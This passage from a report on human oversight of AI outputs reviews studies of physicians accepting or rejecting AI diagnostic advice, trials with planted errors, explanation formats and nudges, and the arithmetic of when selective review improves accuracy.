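The physicians' average accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. Thirty-seven physicians improved, eight stayed the same and one got worse. Across all 736 decisions, they corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right answers to wrong ones.

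The physicians accepted correct advice 64.3% of the time and rejected wrong advice 64.6% of the time. Overall, these rates suggest moderately good judgment, since people who just obeyed the machine would almost never reject its advice. But the rates differed greatly depending on whether the physician thought any source supported CORA's answer.

| | At least one source seemed to support CORA | No source seemed to support CORA |
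|---|---|---|
| Accepted correct advice | 93 of 121 (77%) | 17 of 50 (34%) |
| Rejected wrong advice | 8 of 23 (35%) | 23 of 25 (92%) |

Physicians who had the correct answer nearly always kept it when they saw no support for a wrong one, but abandoned it in 15 of the 23 cases where they thought they saw support.

Checking the sources was still useful. When at least two of three physicians agreed that a source supported CORA's answer, the answer was right 92.9% of the time, compared with 65.8% for the other answers. The problem is sources that are about the right disease or drug but don't establish the answer. Chanda and colleagues think such a source may be more dangerous than none, because it makes the answer look verifiable. AI outputs often cite sources that support only part of a claim, as earlier sections described.

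These results have several limits:

- Only 48 decisions tested whether physicians would reject wrong advice, and only 23 of those involved a source that seemed supportive. The uncertainty range for the 35% runs from 17% to 53%.
- The physicians rated the sources after seeing CORA's answer. Someone already inclined to believe the answer may have read the sources more generously, so the sources may not have caused the change of mind.
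- Every physician saw sources, and nobody got a second attempt without CORA. Some of the improvement could come from thinking about the question again.
- The software highlighted the relevant sentences and hid the names of the guidelines, which doesn't happen in a normal clinic.

A better experiment would vary the answer and the sources separately, for example by pairing a wrong answer with a supporting source, an irrelevant one or none. Chanda and colleagues recommend this too.

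### Trials with planted errors

Wrong answers are fairly rare in studies that use an AI system's real output, so some researchers add them deliberately. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomized trial in Pakistan in 2025. All 44 physicians had taken a 20-hour AI course that covered how to evaluate its output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. Half the physicians got the original recommendations, and the other half got versions with deliberate errors in three of the six cases.

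| | Original advice | Advice with planted errors | Adjusted difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | 14.0 points (8.3 to 19.7) |
| Right first-choice diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% | 18.3 points (10.0 to 26.6) |

The scores cover all six cases, and both groups received sound advice in three of them. If the groups did equally well on those three, the drop on the three with flawed advice was about 28 points. The drop might be larger among physicians who read the flawed advice, since, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, only about 70% of participants in each group consulted ChatGPT.

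The course evidently did not protect the physicians, although the trial can't show whether untrained physicians would have done worse. The trial also had no group without AI advice, so it shows that bad advice is worse than good advice, but not that the physicians would have been better off without ChatGPT. An AI system that gets half its cases badly wrong would be unusual.

The same effect appears in other groups. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes the mammography study mentioned at the start of this report. Twenty-seven radiologists saw ten correct suggestions, which built their confidence, and then 40 more, of which 12 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers, and from 82.3% to 45.5% even among very experienced ones.

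AI explanations may be a particular risk for beginners. In *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration*, Teng, Tan and colleagues (2026) randomized 111 medical students. Misleading AI explanations made the students' diagnoses less accurate, while correct ones did not significantly improve accuracy compared with no explanation. The students' confidence also did not reliably distinguish their right answers from their wrong ones.

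### Evidence that explanations help

*The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) reached a more favorable conclusion. In the study, 101 American radiologists diagnosed 20 real cases with scans. Some worked alone, and the others saw GPT-4's output in one of three formats: a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of five possible diagnoses, or step-by-step reasoning. Radiologists who saw the step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those who worked alone (5.3 to 19.2) and 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw a bare diagnosis.

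Spitzer and colleagues' data only weakly support their conclusion that explanations help doctors notice and correct the model's mistakes. When GPT-4's diagnosis and explanation were both wrong, radiologists gave the same wrong diagnosis 30.4% of the time with step-by-step reasoning and 30.6% with a bare diagnosis. So the reasoning doesn't appear to have made them either more gullible or better at catching errors.

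Part of the benefit of step-by-step reasoning may have come from more accurate advice. GPT-4 was right in 80% of cases when it reasoned step by step and 75% when it gave only a diagnosis. Step-by-step reasoning still had an advantage after a statistical adjustment for this difference, but the advantage was no longer significant when the analysis was limited to cases where all the formats were equally right or equally wrong.

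The list of five diagnoses had the worst result. When the first diagnosis and its explanation were wrong, radiologists gave that diagnosis 80% of the time. This is surprising, because doctors normally list several possibilities to avoid settling on one too early. The comparison is imperfect, since GPT-4 failed on different cases in different formats, and a radiologist might have made the same mistake without its help. Still, a hospital shouldn't assume that a longer or more doctor-like explanation leads to better checking.

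### Helping reviewers notice

If people can't easily tell when to be suspicious, software could try to tell them. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, tested this on 72 physicians trained in AI. All of them could consult ChatGPT-5.1's advice on six cases, and the advice on three of these contained planted errors. Half the physicians also saw two cues. One was ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical tests, as a reminder that it makes mistakes. The other was a green, yellow or red light rating the advice on each case. According to Veeva's listing of the trial, which has the same title, the ratings came from Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1.

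Physicians who saw the cues scored 7.6 points higher. The uncertainty range runs from 1.4 to 13.9, so the true benefit could be small or substantial. The trial tested both cues together, so it can't show which one worked. The overall score combines results for sound and flawed advice, so on its own it can't show whether the cues made physicians too suspicious of sound advice.

A bigger concern is that the lights may not work on real mistakes. The researchers inserted the errors, and GPT-5.1 may find it easier to recognize a planted error than one it would make. The other two models may share some of its blind spots, as AI judges often do. A green light on a wrong answer could then have the same effect as a source that only seems to support the answer.

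Another approach is to have doctors commit to an answer before they see the AI's. In Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, a researcher named Xu reports that people deferred more to an AI recommendation when they saw it first. Physicians did too, especially when the recommendation came with an explanation. The dermatologist who looked at the AI result before the photograph of the mole used the riskier order. But answering first is not enough by itself, since the physicians in the CORA study all did so and many still gave up correct answers.

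A hospital can measure the two rates for its own staff by collecting past cases with known answers, including some where the AI was wrong, and having doctors record an answer before and after they see the output. It should mostly use the system's real mistakes, since planted ones may be easier or harder to spot. It also needs many cases where the AI was wrong, because even with 48 such decisions in the CORA study, the uncertainty range for the 64.6% ran from 51% to 78%.

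### When the AI is better than the reviewer

The assumption so far that a reviewer improves the result is doubtful if the AI is more accurate than the reviewer. In October 2026, Microsoft published a study in *Science* of MAI-DxO, a system that works through a case by asking questions and ordering tests. According to IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Claims Its New Medical AI Diagnostic Orchestrator Is Better at Diagnosing*, the system correctly diagnosed 83.2% of 304 very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Generalist physicians, who could use reference materials, were right on 36.1%. On 325 emergency department cases, the figures were 80.3% and 46.8%.

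The advantage isn't specific to one product. UA.News' *Microsoft AI diagnosed 83% of complex cases in simulation* reports that GPT-5 with a short prompt got 78.9% of the hard cases right, so most of MAI-DxO's accuracy came from the underlying model.

Doctors using a good model also tend to be less accurate than the model alone. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) ran a trial with 50 physicians in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*. According to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, the median score was 76% for physicians with access to a language model and 74% for those without it. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without it. In the CORA study too, physicians who saw the system's answers were no more accurate than the system. In an analysis of 106 experiments described by the medical reference service epocrates, pairing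 people with AI improved results when the people were better than the AI and worsened them when the AI was better.

A short calculation shows when review helps. Let a be the share of AI outputs that are right, d the share of wrong outputs that the reviewer corrects, and f the share of right outputs that the reviewer wrongly overturns. Review adds (1 − a)d right answers and removes af, so it raises accuracy only when

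(1 − a)d > af.

If the AI is right 83% of the time, the share of its wrong outputs that a reviewer corrects (d) must be almost five times the share of its right outputs that the reviewer overturns (f), or accuracy will fall (0.83/0.17 = 4.9). A reviewer who overturns 10% of the right outputs must therefore correct at least 49% of the wrong ones. Generalists who solve 36% of such cases alone may well correct fewer than that. The objection is a good one for cases like these, where having a doctor reconsider every diagnosis could lead to more deaths.

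### What the simulated cases leave out

The Microsoft study compared doctors with the system but did not test doctors reviewing the system's output, so it provides a but not d or f. UA.News also points out that the comparison did not include the specialists and teams who usually handle such hard cases.

Libnanews' *Medical Diagnosis* describes further differences from ordinary care:

- The emergency cases all had an identifiable complaint and a final diagnosis. Many real patients have neither when they arrive.
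- All the exchanges were in writing. If the file did not contain a requested result, the software could generate one.
- Clinicians reviewed 71 of the emergency cases and corrected 13 of the reference diagnoses, so some of the unreviewed ones may also be wrong.
- The study scored diagnoses. It did not measure whether treatment was safe or what happened to the patients.

The second difference matters most for contestability. In a simulation, the patient exists only as a file, so the file can't be out of date. Outdated information caused both the wrong apixaban dose and the oversight about the bleeding mole. Correcting each error took someone with access to the patient, because better reasoning would not have fixed it.

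Microsoft plans a study with Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston in which consenting patients will use the system alongside their normal care. That should give a better idea of how much of the system's accuracy carries over to real patients.

### Selective review

A hospital can have a person review only some of an AI system's diagnoses. In a constructed example, the system makes 1,000 diagnoses, of which 830 are right. The reviewer corrects 30% of the wrong diagnoses they see and overturns 10% of the right ones. The hospital could have them review every case, or only 150 cases where there is a specific reason for doubt, such as an objection from the patient, an old measurement or a missing test. Of those 150 diagnoses, 70 are wrong.

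| | Reviews all 1,000 | Reviews the 150 doubtful cases |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong diagnoses corrected | 51 of 170 | 21 of 70 |
| Right diagnoses overturned | 83 of 830 | 8 of 80 |
| Final diagnoses that are right | 798 | 843 |

The reviewer is equally skilled in both columns. Reviewing everything lowers accuracy from 83% to about 80%, while reviewing only the doubtful cases raises it to about 84%. In practice, accuracy in the second column might be higher, since a reviewer who has just learned that the mole bled has information the AI lacked.

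The benefit of review depends on how well the hospital picks the cases. If it sent 150 cases at random, the reviewer would correct about eight wrong diagnoses and overturn about 12 right ones. If it sent only cases that raised doubt, the reviewer wouldn't see the 100 wrong diagnoses that raised none, so the hospital still needs to audit a random sample to find out what it is missing. The auditor doesn't have to change a diagnosis just because they would have made a different one.

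The hospital could also require a reviewer to name the fact that justifies an override, such as a new symptom or a wrong dose. That should lower f, because "I see it differently" would no longer be enough. It might also lower d, since experienced doctors sometimes sense that something is wrong before they can say what. The trials described here don't show which effect is larger.

Counting right answers also gives every error the same weight. If an AI system's rare mistakes are fatal and the reviewer's mistakes are mostly harmless, review can be worthwhile even when it lowers accuracy. Patients may also have a right to challenge a diagnosis, regardless of the effect on average accuracy.

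Regular use of AI may erode the skills that supervision depends on, as epocrates notes, so the reviewers may get worse over time. A hospital that relies on selective review should keep measuring d and f, because a doctor who sees only 150 of every 1,000 cases gets less practice than one who sees them all.

### Researchers and laboratory decisions

Much less is known about how scientists check AI outputs. Gautam and Choi (2026), in *How Researchers Navigate Accountability, Transparency, and Trust When Using AI Tools*, watched 15 researchers think aloud while using AI for early-stage work in sessions of 60 to 90 minutes. The researchers explored a topic with a language-model tool of their choice, followed citations in Research Rabbit, and used Elicit to find papers and judge AI-written summaries.

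Gautam and Choi report that the AI outputs sounded equally confident whether or not the evidence was good, so the researchers using them struggled to know what to check most carefully. These researchers also struggled to tell where the content came from. Their trust varied with the task and was easily lost. They developed their own ways to compensate, but this took effort, and Gautam and Choi conclude that AI often adds to the mental work of research instead of reducing it.

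This fits the clinical results fairly well. In both settings, people look for signs that an output needs checking, and those signs are unreliable. But the study did not count how many errors the researchers caught. Most of the participants were doctoral students, and many had learned to do research before AI tools were common, so newer students might check less. People who know they are being watched may also check more than usual.

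Only a few of the 15 worked in fields close to biology, such as neuroscience and biomedical imaging, and none of the tasks involved an experiment. No laboratory study appears to have done what the trials with planted errors did, by giving biologists both sound and flawed AI proposals and measuring which ones they act on. The two rates are therefore unknown for someone deciding whether to test a strain or accept an agent's analysis of a drug screen.

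It would be fairly easy to test whether seeing an AI agent's full log helps reviewers catch its errors. Researchers could give biologists 20 of the agent's analyses, some with a fault such as a rule that discards valid samples. Half the biologists would get the full log and half only the conclusion. Each would decide whether to accept the result, repeat the analysis or run a follow-up experiment. The researchers would count the faulty analyses each group accepted, the sound ones it rejected and the hours it spent.
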